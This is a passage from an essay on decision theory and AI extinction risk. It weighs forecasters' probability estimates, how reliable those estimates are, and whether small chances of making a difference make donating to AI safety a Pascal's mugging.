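| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive today | Expected loss of future lives |
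|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum, within a decade) | 800 million | 10 trillion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 30 million | 380 billion |
| 1 in a million (superforecasters, by 2030) | 8,000 | 100 million |
| 2 in 10 million (Thorstad, for "doom" by 2070) | 1,600 | 20 million |
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | 12,500 |
| 1 in 10^12 | 0.008 | 100 |

In every row, future lives make up more than 99.9% of the total loss, so someone who counts them will always seem to be relying on them, even when the argument doesn't need them. Among people alive today, a 0.38% chance of extinction still means 30 million expected deaths. A 1 in 10^12 chance means less than a hundredth of a death, so only future lives could justify much effort to prevent extinction.

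The first column also shows why the argument from present lives cannot become a true Pascal's mugging. A mugger responds to disbelief by promising a larger payoff, but the number of people alive is fixed at about 8 billion. If the probability of extinction falls by a factor of a thousand, so do the expected deaths, because the stakes cannot be raised to compensate.

The charge of Pascal's mugging fully applies to extinction probabilities below about 1 in 8 billion, where the expected number of deaths is less than one. Hardly any published estimates are that low, apart from the seven answers of zero in the 2022 tournament. Anyone who meant zero literally can't be mugged this way, because any payoff multiplied by zero is zero.

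For expensive measures, the argument from present lives fails at higher probabilities of extinction. If preventing one death is worth £1 million, the figure HSE used in 2001, removing the whole risk would be worth £30 trillion at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, £1.6 billion on Thorstad's figure and £8,000 at 1 in 10^12. A measure that cost £1 trillion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile only if the probability of extinction was at least 1 in 800, or 0.125%. The superforecasters' median is about three times that, but the 0.088% median of those who were best at predicting other people's answers is slightly too low.

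An argument that fails this test isn't necessarily a mugging. At 0.088%, counting Carey's dozen generations, each at a tenth of the weight we give our own, would make the £1 trillion measure worthwhile again. Someone who relied on this reasoning would be asking people to care moderately about their descendants, which most people already do.

On Thorstad's figure, the same measure would save only 160 expected lives among people now alive, or about 350 with those descendants included, at nearly £3 billion each. To justify it, a supporter would have to count at least several thousand times as many future people as are alive today, and multiply that number by a probability of 1 in 5 million. Thorstad could reasonably call that a mugging. He would have a much weaker case against a £100 million research programme that removed the same tenth of the risk, because the programme would cost about £600,000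 for each expected life saved among people now alive.

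## Could the true probability be negligible although the published ones are not?

The reply that the estimates are too large for a Pascal's mugging depends on the published numbers being roughly right, but they might all be far too high. For the true risk to be one in a million, the superforecasters' 0.38% would have to be 3,800 times too high and the AI experts' 3% would have to be 30,000 times too high. Errors that large would be unacceptable in most fields, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction, and some of the evidence on how people arrive at these numbers gives reason to doubt them.

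### The unreliability argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against relying on such forecasts. They accept that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but they argue that nobody has given a good reason to believe 10%, or any other figure. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence.

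A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past cases, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment. Past cases work well for car insurance. An insurer looks at accidents among a group of similar drivers, called a reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder in geopolitics. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, has noted that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

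People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it. They concede that extinction from AI differs from other events only in degree.

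Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of direct observations. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI start from a guess at how many computations a human brain performs. Even an exact figure would only suggest when AI might match people, not whether people could control it.

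The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers for 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written explanations and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and kill us by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

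Hubinger's estimate prompted more such complaints in 2026. Gold contrasts AI forecasters with epidemiologists in the COVID debates, who could study whole populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. He thinks developers should explain how AI could go wrong and leave out the number. Harford quotes Hinton's admission that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", and doubts that even an accurate figure would help much. He recalls a mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would still want mainframes. Similarly, a government could know that the risk was exactly 3% and have no idea how to reduce it.

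Governments still have to decide what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks often have to work with contested numbers based on experts' qualitative judgments. It compares AI researchers who warn of disaster with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, who also had no large trials to draw on.

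Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict what people may do, since a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. This principle is about who has to justify a policy, and it doesn't show that the risk is small, since someone could hold it even if the risk were 3%. They themselves say that the forecasts may be vast overestimates but that nobody can know.

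A reader pointed out in a comment that the uncertainty also affects the essay's own conclusion. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk, which is another forecast without a reference class. It recommends policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether they should also do good if the risk is high.

### Why good track records don't settle the question

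Superforecasters earned their reputation on everyday questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that this proves little about rare events. Forecaster F knows the exact probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, and G's score suffers very little on those. To be 95% sure that F would outscore G, an assessor would need about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, two common ways to grade forecasts.

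Underestimates of small probabilities, by contrast, show up quickly. If a forecaster gives a one-in-a-million chance to events that really happen 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen within 300 questions. Under logarithmic scoring, the forecaster then receives a heavy penalty, which is infinite if the forecast was zero. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsure forecasters have an incentive to report a number near the top of their range. This incentive hardly applies to extinction itself, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty, and the tournament's scoring for 2100 rewarded people for predicting each other's answers. But forecasters might carry over habits from questions that did have penalties.

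The tournament's organisers knew about these problems. Three months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Nassim Taleb and colleagues had accused superforecasting researchers of claiming to measure extreme risks with "sports-like tournaments". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that this had never been the purpose of their research.

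### A change of wording that cut the answer 600,000-fold

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

The organisers then asked people from the same sample again, with two changes. They first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than the 2% from the first version of the question.

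Because both changes came at once, the survey can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the format. Percentages may discourage very small answers, since most people see them in settings such as elections and exam results, where figures below 1% are rare. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on the other without changing their mind. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger said that when the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that was left. Those people were trying to say "very low" on whatever scale they had, so 1 in 30 million was no better a measurement of their views than 2%.

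Examples can also make answers more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

Other polls confirm that the public's estimates are unstable. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Officials can also struggle to estimate the risk. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the probability of doom at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were roughly a thousand times lower.

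This is the best evidence that the published estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. As of Karger's interview in September 2024, the researchers had not yet tried the second version on superforecasters or experts. If it lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by two-thirds as many orders of magnitude as it lowered the public's, their estimate would fall to about 1 in 2 million.

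However, there is good reason to expect a much smaller effect, because the superforecasters gave tiny percentages elsewhere on the same form. Their median was 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030 and 0.0043% for extinction from natural causes by 2100. Since they answered 0.0001% for AI by 2030 and 0.38% for AI by 2100, the percentage format wasn't keeping their answers near 1%. The AI experts' 0.02% for 2030 suggests that it wasn't keeping most of their answers there either.

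### Who took part, and what they had read

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high partly because of who makes them. People become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and some people who worry about AI declare a high probability of doom to show their commitment.

The tournament's experts had closer ties to effective altruism than its superforecasters did, but a rough calculation limits how much this could matter. Among all the experts, 42% had attended one of the movement's meetups. Suppose the same share of the 29 AI experts, or 12 people, had done so, and that they gave the 12 highest answers. The median of the other 17 would be the ninth-lowest of the original answers. A quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less, so this median would be at least about 0.25%. Even then, the remaining experts would roughly agree with the superforecasters.

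The superforecasters may have been unusually worried too. Karger told 80,000 Hours that three superforecasters had turned down his invitation because they thought the risks weren't real. Others may have stayed away without telling him. But only about a dozen of the 88 who answered gave a probability below one in a million, so it would have taken roughly 60 more people with that opinion to bring the median that low. Karger also thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend months forecasting them.

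The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, which could also have influenced the answers. Four of them were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and the AI experts' first private forecasts had a median of 6%, though it fell to 3% by the end. The superforecasters began at 0.5% and ended at 0.38%, so any anchoring towards 5% was weak. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that the list had lowered other people's estimates, because they took 10% to be the highest respectable estimate and didn't want to exceed it.

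Persuasion can also change estimates. Kestin and Soares report that the median in their Harvard audience rose from the 40–60% band to 70% after a single event. An estimate that changes this much after one event isn't a stable measurement. But the tournament's participants argued for months without changing their estimates much, so the Harvard result is weak evidence about them.

### Forecasts that have come due

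By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants' accuracy. Superforecasters and experts did almost equally well. Both groups easily beat the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

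Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

If we count the four measures as a single test because the same general progress drove them all, the result favours the experts' expectations about AI by about 2.5 to 1. But the experts did worse than the superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to be $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was $7.50. Experts may simply expect faster change than superforecasters do, which would make their forecasts more accurate only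 when a technology advances quickly.

More recent forecasts show the same pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also underestimated progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

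Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This matters because extinction would require AI to act on the physical world as well as to reason well. A sceptic could accept that AI keeps setting records in mathematics and still argue that forecasters have been right about how slowly it changes everything else.

The superforecasters' low figure for extinction rested partly on their belief that AGI was unlikely by 2070. Their errors about AI progress are therefore a reason to raise that figure, but they don't show by how much. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, from AI or anything else, so track records don't justify dismissing either the worried forecasters or the sceptics.

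### Allowing for the chance of being wrong

Sceptics can be mistaken as well, and the mathematics of being mistaken works against anyone who gives a very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

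P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

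Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. One statistical study suggested that between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 medical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. One of the safety arguments for the RHIC collider had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

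The same formula applies to someone who is fairly sure that AI can't kill everyone. Suppose they have 90% credence, or confidence, in an argument that puts the risk at 1 in 10 million, and 10% credence that the AI experts' 3% is right instead. Their overall probability is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. This is close to the superforecasters' median, although the person thinks the risk is almost certainly minute. The table shows how the result changes as they become more confident.

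| Credence that 3% is right (the rest goes to 1 in 10 million) | Overall probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 330 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 320,000 |
| 0.003% | 1 in a million |

To keep the overall probability below one in a million, they must give the experts' estimate less than about a 1 in 33,000 chance of being right. If they use the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% instead, they must give it less than about a 1 in 4,200 chance.

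Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters with a range of possible probabilities in mind score best under the usual rules by reporting the mean of that range. They suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call the forecasters' belief. In the example, the median is 1 in 10 million and the mean is 0.3%. The mean is the right number to use for a decision. A doctor who thinks a lump has a 90% chance of being harmless doesn't tell the patient to ignore it, because there is a 10% chance that it is harmful.

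The true risk could well be negligible, in the sense that AI may turn out to be a technology that could never have killed everyone. But a person who doesn't know whether AI is that kind of technology still has to act on a probability that covers both cases.

Uncertainty also lowers high estimates, but usually by much less. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that when an estimate is high, the real risk can't be a hundred times higher but could be orders of magnitude lower. That is true of the AI experts' 3%. But if there is a 50% chance that the experts are wrong and the risk is zero, the overall probability falls only to 1.5%, and if there is a 99% chance, it falls to 0.03%.

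### How much credence has the higher estimate earned?

An obvious weakness of the reply from uncertainty is that it could raise the probability of any alarming claim just because someone has made it. Someone who gave 10% credence to Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecast of an alien landing would have to accept an 8% chance that aliens will arrive within ten years. The calculation is only as good as the reason for giving the alarming view 10% credence, or any credence at all.

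Critics raised a version of this objection against Ord and colleagues, saying that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. They accept that their own paper might also be mistaken. But even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

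AI differs from the pencil because many people who understand the technology have described how it might kill everyone, and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies took those descriptions seriously enough to debate them for weeks. It differs from the alien landing because the worried experts did about as well as the superforecasters on the questions resolved so far, and better on those about AI. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, also gave high estimates.

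None of this shows that 3% is correct. The worried forecasters' opinions aren't independent, and they have no tested theory. At least some members of the public would have given a far lower figure on a different form. A critic could reasonably cut the credence given to the worried forecasters' estimate from 10% to 1%. The resulting probability would be 0.03%, about three times Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and four times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable over the same period. At 0.1% credence, it would be 1 in 33,000, below both thresholds.

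A credence below 1 in 33,000 is much harder to defend. A sceptic who holds it would expect to be wrong no more than about once in 33,000 disputes like this one, with specialists of similar standing on the other side. The recent record of forecasts about AI doesn't suggest that anyone is that reliable. The superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and it happened within three years.

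The formula is meant for the conclusion of a single argument, not for somebody's overall opinion. If a figure such as Thorstad's 1 in 5 million already includes the chance that his arguments are wrong, applying the formula again would count that chance twice. But for the overall probability to be that low, a sceptic must be remarkably confident, with a credence of no more than 1 in 150,000 that the probability is 3%.

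### Median, mean or geometric mean?

One could treat each tournament participant's answer as a separate opinion and combine them, instead of choosing credences by hand. Counting experts on all subjects, 163 people answered the question about extinction from AI by 2100, and seven of them said zero. The table shows the results of converting the answers to annual risks, combining them in different ways and converting each result back to a total over 78 years.

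| Method | Annual risk | Total by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, without the zeros | 1 in 830 | 9% |
| Median, without the zeros | 1 in 7,800 | 1% |
| Geometric mean, without the zeros | 1 in 18,000 | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean, with each zero as 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.1% |

The total for the mean is somewhat too high because averaging annual risks gives extra weight to the most pessimistic forecasters. Restoring the zeros would lower the mean by only about 4%.

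The mean corresponds to the calculation with credences because it treats every answer as equally likely to be right, so a few people can change it a lot. About eight participants gave 37% or more, and their answers would contribute at least 1.9 percentage points to a simple average of the original answers. If some of them were careless or wanted to send a message, the mean is much too high.

The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees. If 49% of a group thought a bridge would certainly collapse and 51% thought it perfectly safe, their median estimate of the probability of collapse would be zero, but few people would drive across.

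The geometric mean gives a factor of ten the same weight at any scale, so an answer of one in a billion can lower it as much as a much higher answer raises it. This suits numbers spread over many orders of magnitude, but it assumes that forecasters can tell one in a billion from one in a million, which nobody has shown. It also requires removing any zeros or replacing them with an arbitrary small number.

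The choice of method changes the estimate by a factor of about 75, enough to move it across HSE's limit for the public. Even the lowest figure in the table is about twelve times Buffon's cutoff. Giving nearly all the weight to the most sceptical tenth of the participants could bring the estimate down to that cutoff, but nothing in their records on the questions with known outcomes justifies that.

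## Does the small chance that one action makes a difference revive the objection?

Even if everyone agreed that the chance of extinction from AI was 0.38%, a donor could not decide from that number alone whether to give money to prevent it. The donor also needs to know the difference-making probability, which is the chance that this particular donation prevents extinction. A critic can accept that 0.38% is far too large to ignore and still conclude that asking one person for money is a Pascal's mugging, because that person's chance of preventing extinction is many thousands of times smaller.

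Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls this the No Difference Argument and rejects it. The argument assumes that people may treat probabilities below some very small cutoff as zero, and that the probability to compare with the cutoff is the chance that one action makes a difference.

### One of a thousand contributors

Suppose a research programme would remove a hundredth of the 0.38% risk, and 1,000 people pay for it in equal shares. Let p be the probability of extinction, f the fraction of that risk the programme removes, and n the number of contributors. Each contributor's difference-making probability d is

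d = p × f ÷ n = 0.0038 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000000038

This is 3.8 in 100 million, or about 1 in 26 million. Multiplying it by the 8 billion people alive gives 304 expected lives.

| What someone does | Chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives saved among people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the whole risk | 1 in 263 | 30 million |
| Runs the programme | 1 in 26,000 | 304,000 |
| Pays a thousandth of its cost | 1 in 26 million | 304 |

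Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would rule out both the whole programme and each contribution to it. A cutoff of one in a million would rule out only the individual contributions. Each contribution's chance of preventing extinction is 76 million times Monton's cutoff. That chance is also about the same as a driver's chance of dying on a ten-mile trip, a risk that most drivers think justifies wearing a seat belt.

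The contributor will almost certainly save nobody, and the expected 304 lives saved come entirely from the one-in-26-million chance that the contribution saves everyone. This resembles the mugger's offer, except that the number of lives at stake is fixed.

Dividing by 1,000 gives only the average effect of a contribution. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that an extra person usually adds less than the average, because 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. But if the programme would collapse if any contributor left, one person's departure would lose all 304,000 lives the programme was expected to save.

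### A donation of $10,000

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which argues that the far-future effects of our most important decisions matter more than their other effects. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1% over the next century. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, which gives it at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe. They call the 0.1% highly conservative, but admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how cost-effective AI safety work is.

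If the effect is proportional to the money, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. (Greaves and MacAskill write $10 billion instead of $1 billion at one point, but this result requires $1 billion.) They think proportionality is roughly right, because charities accept donations of any size and the first dollars usually do more good than later ones.

They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $10,000 saves 2.5 lives. A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving everyone now alive is worth only 0.8 lives, and slightly less if some of the catastrophes wouldn't kill everyone. If only present people count, the bednets are about three times as good. Greaves and MacAskill reach the opposite conclusion because they also count future people. Even with their most restricted estimate, 100 trillion future lives, the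 same donation is worth 10,000 lives.

The result depends on the estimate of the risk. If the probability of extinction is 0.38% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of that risk, the donation saves three present lives in expectation, slightly more than bednets would. On Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million, it saves about 0.0002 lives. A small donor who accepts Thorstad's figure would have to count enormous numbers of future people to justify the donation, and Pascal's mugging is a serious objection to that reasoning.

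Greaves and MacAskill consider this worry one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They reply that people already guard against one-in-a-million risks, such as dying while cycling 35 miles, and that a society spending $1 billion has a better than one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. They are less sure about individual donors, because few everyday precautions guard against a chance of 1 in 10 billion. They suspect our intuitions about such small numbers are unreliable, and tentatively conclude that the objection fails.

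### What happens if everyone ignores small differences

Kosonen shows how a donor might apply a cutoff to the chance of making a difference. The donor separates three possibilities: AI causes a catastrophe whatever the donor does, AI causes one only if the donor keeps the money, or AI causes no catastrophe either way. The donation matters only in the second case. If that case has a 1 in 10 billion chance and the donor ignores it, giving to AI safety achieves nothing in the donor's calculation, and the money should go to bednets.

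This rule can lead to circular preferences. In one of Kosonen's examples, the cutoff is 2% and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. A donor can save two lives from malaria, reduce the risk to 3%, or reduce it to 4% and save one life. Comparing the options two at a time, the donor prefers reducing the risk to 3% over saving two lives, because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. The donor also prefers saving two lives over the mixed option, because a difference of one point is too small to count. But the donor prefers the mixed option over reducing the risk to 3%, because it saves a life and the risks again differ by only one point.

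Her main objection is that a group can fail to prevent a disaster if each member ignores tiny chances. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it, and 50 million defence systems can each fire at it at a small cost. If each has a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the asteroid and all of them fire, the chance that at least one hits it is 99.3%. But an operator who ignores chances below one in a million will see no reason to fire, and if every operator reasons this way, no one fires and the asteroid will almost certainly kill everyone.

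To avoid this result, defenders of a cutoff could ask whether the group as a whole has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen argues that the No Difference Argument then fails, because everyone working on AI safety, taken together, has such a chance. If defenders refuse to consider the group, they have to accept the outcome of the asteroid case, which counts against using any cutoff. She made the same case in a working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023).

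Kosonen supports her claim about the group with the estimate that spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is above Condorcet's cutoff but only a tenth of Buffon's. If the risk is 0.38%, a group has to remove at least 2.6% of it for its chance of success to reach Buffon's cutoff.

Considering the group also creates new problems, as Kosonen acknowledges. It is unclear who belongs to the group, and whether it matters that the other members ignore small chances themselves. What one person ought to do may also depend on the choices of strangers in a distant galaxy. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of her argument, objects that people who judge acts by their consequences have no reason to care about a probability that depends on choices only others can make. This is a good objection to repairing a cutoff by considering the group, but it doesn't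 affect people who use no cutoff. They can compare the 304 expected lives with whatever else the money would do.

### Voting, war and legislation

Voting is similar. Suppose one voter has a 1 in 50 million chance of deciding a national election, about half the contributor's chance of preventing extinction. Many people still think they should vote, and one common explanation is that the result affects millions. That explanation fails if the voter rounds the chance down to zero, which is why Kokotajlo counted voting among the ordinary acts that a cutoff would undermine.

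Greaves and MacAskill add the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier hardly improved any other person's prospects, but Greaves and MacAskill think that people in at least some situations like this have a duty to act, and that the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake. They concede that these examples don't involve giving up a chance to save many identified people, whereas donating to AI safety might.

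This concession matters to anyone who doubts that many small benefits can outweigh one large benefit. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* that such doubts conflict with longtermism. They are also a reason not to make the contribution, which lowers each living person's risk of death by 3.8 in 100 million, while a bednet gives one child a far larger benefit. Someone who refuses to add up small benefits should buy the bednet, even if they don't object to acting on small probabilities.

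Voting also differs from AI safety work because the votes together are certain to decide the election, while a thousand contributions to safety research may together achieve nothing. Kosonen notes that even if vast numbers of people faced the same mugger, their combined chance of a reward would still be tiny, because he either has magic powers or doesn't. AI safety probably falls between these cases. If current methods can't make advanced AI safe, all the money spent on them may be wasted, but separate groups trying different methods could improve the overall chance of success.

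A government's chance of making a difference need not be tiny. A law that halved a 0.38% risk would have a 1 in 526 chance of preventing extinction, 19 times Buffon's cutoff. If one company accounted for a fifth of the risk, its decision to stop would have a 1 in 1,300 chance. But governments are made up of individuals, and a legislator with a 1 in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote on that law would have only about a 1 in 530,000 chance of preventing extinction. If every legislator applied Buffon's cutoff to their own vote, the risk of extinction would give none of them a reason to vote for the law.

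### Has anyone shown that the risk can be cut by this much?

In his October 2026 post, Gowers offers no evidence that mathematicians can achieve the 0.1% reduction behind his figure of eight million expected lives. The institute he advises was a month old at the time. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks and to encourage ways of addressing them. Gowers reports that its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

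Other calculations start from an assumed reduction too. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one extra career in the field lowers the risk by 49 in a million. At that rate, about 20 people could achieve Gowers's 0.1%. The article calls its models "extremely naive" and assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. If that workforce could cut the risk by at most 0.38 percentage points, each extra career would lower it by slightly less than one in a million, and it would take over 1,000 careers to reach 0.1%.

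*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* includes a low and a middle estimate. The low estimate assumes that 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, and the middle estimate assumes that 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%. Each researcher's chance of preventing extinction is then 1 in 100 million under the low estimate and 1 in 100,000 under the middle one, so a cutoff of 1 in a million would make only the first chance negligible.

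Thorstad (2023) thinks that supporters of such work make large reductions in risk sound small. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* examines Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that humanity could otherwise last for a billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, so the seemingly small reduction would mean making every century roughly 100,000 times safer, and people alive today have little control over risks that far ahead.

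Thorstad also objects that people saved from one danger may die from another. One study estimated, using one of its three models, that a $250 billion programme against engineered and natural diseases would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this with a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, and assumed that the programme helped only in the present century. The cost rose to $35,000 to $100,000 per year of life saved.

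Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a low chance that the danger is temporary makes the expected future enormous. That dispute hardly affects the example's figure of 304 lives, which counts only people alive now. But if Thorstad is right, a donor with a much smaller chance of making a difference can't easily make up for it by counting future people.

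Thorstad's distinction between absolute and relative reductions in risk applies to people alive now. Lowering a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points is a relative reduction of only 1%. On Thorstad's own estimate, a reduction that large would be impossible because the total risk is below 0.1%.

So nobody has shown that a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is achievable, and the assumption that the imaginary programme removes a hundredth of the risk is also a guess. Barnett and Scher (2025) think catastrophe is likely by default, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists many open questions about how to reduce the risk. Some safety work might even increase it. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thinks this could easily happen, for instance if researchers exaggerate their progress and give others false hope. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic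 to say that such work is as likely to do harm as good. They are probably right, but a donor should subtract the chance of doing harm before multiplying by 8 billion.

### Preventing a risk and imposing one

Suppose one person declines to make the contribution in the example, and a company releases a product with a 3.8 in 100 million chance of killing everyone. The person forgoes saving 304 expected lives and the company causes the same number of expected deaths, but most people would judge the company more harshly.

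One reason is that people are usually free to choose which good causes to support. Nobody can support them all, and someone who buys bednets instead has wronged nobody. The company, however, can avoid causing the 304 expected deaths simply by not releasing the product. British safety law similarly requires a factory's owner to reduce the risk to its neighbours but doesn't require a passer-by to pay for the work.

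Greaves and MacAskill also rely on this distinction. They claim that people ought to help the far future when doing so breaks no serious side-constraint, a moral rule that forbids certain acts even for a good end. Giving to one charity instead of another breaks no such rule, but endangering people without their consent might. A person could therefore accept the No Difference Argument as a reason not to donate and still deny that a company may impose an equally small risk.

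The company could reply that each person's objection is trivial, because the product adds only 0.038 micromorts to anyone's risk of death. As with the food additive, that reply may answer each person's objection but not a regulator's.

### "Someone else would build it"

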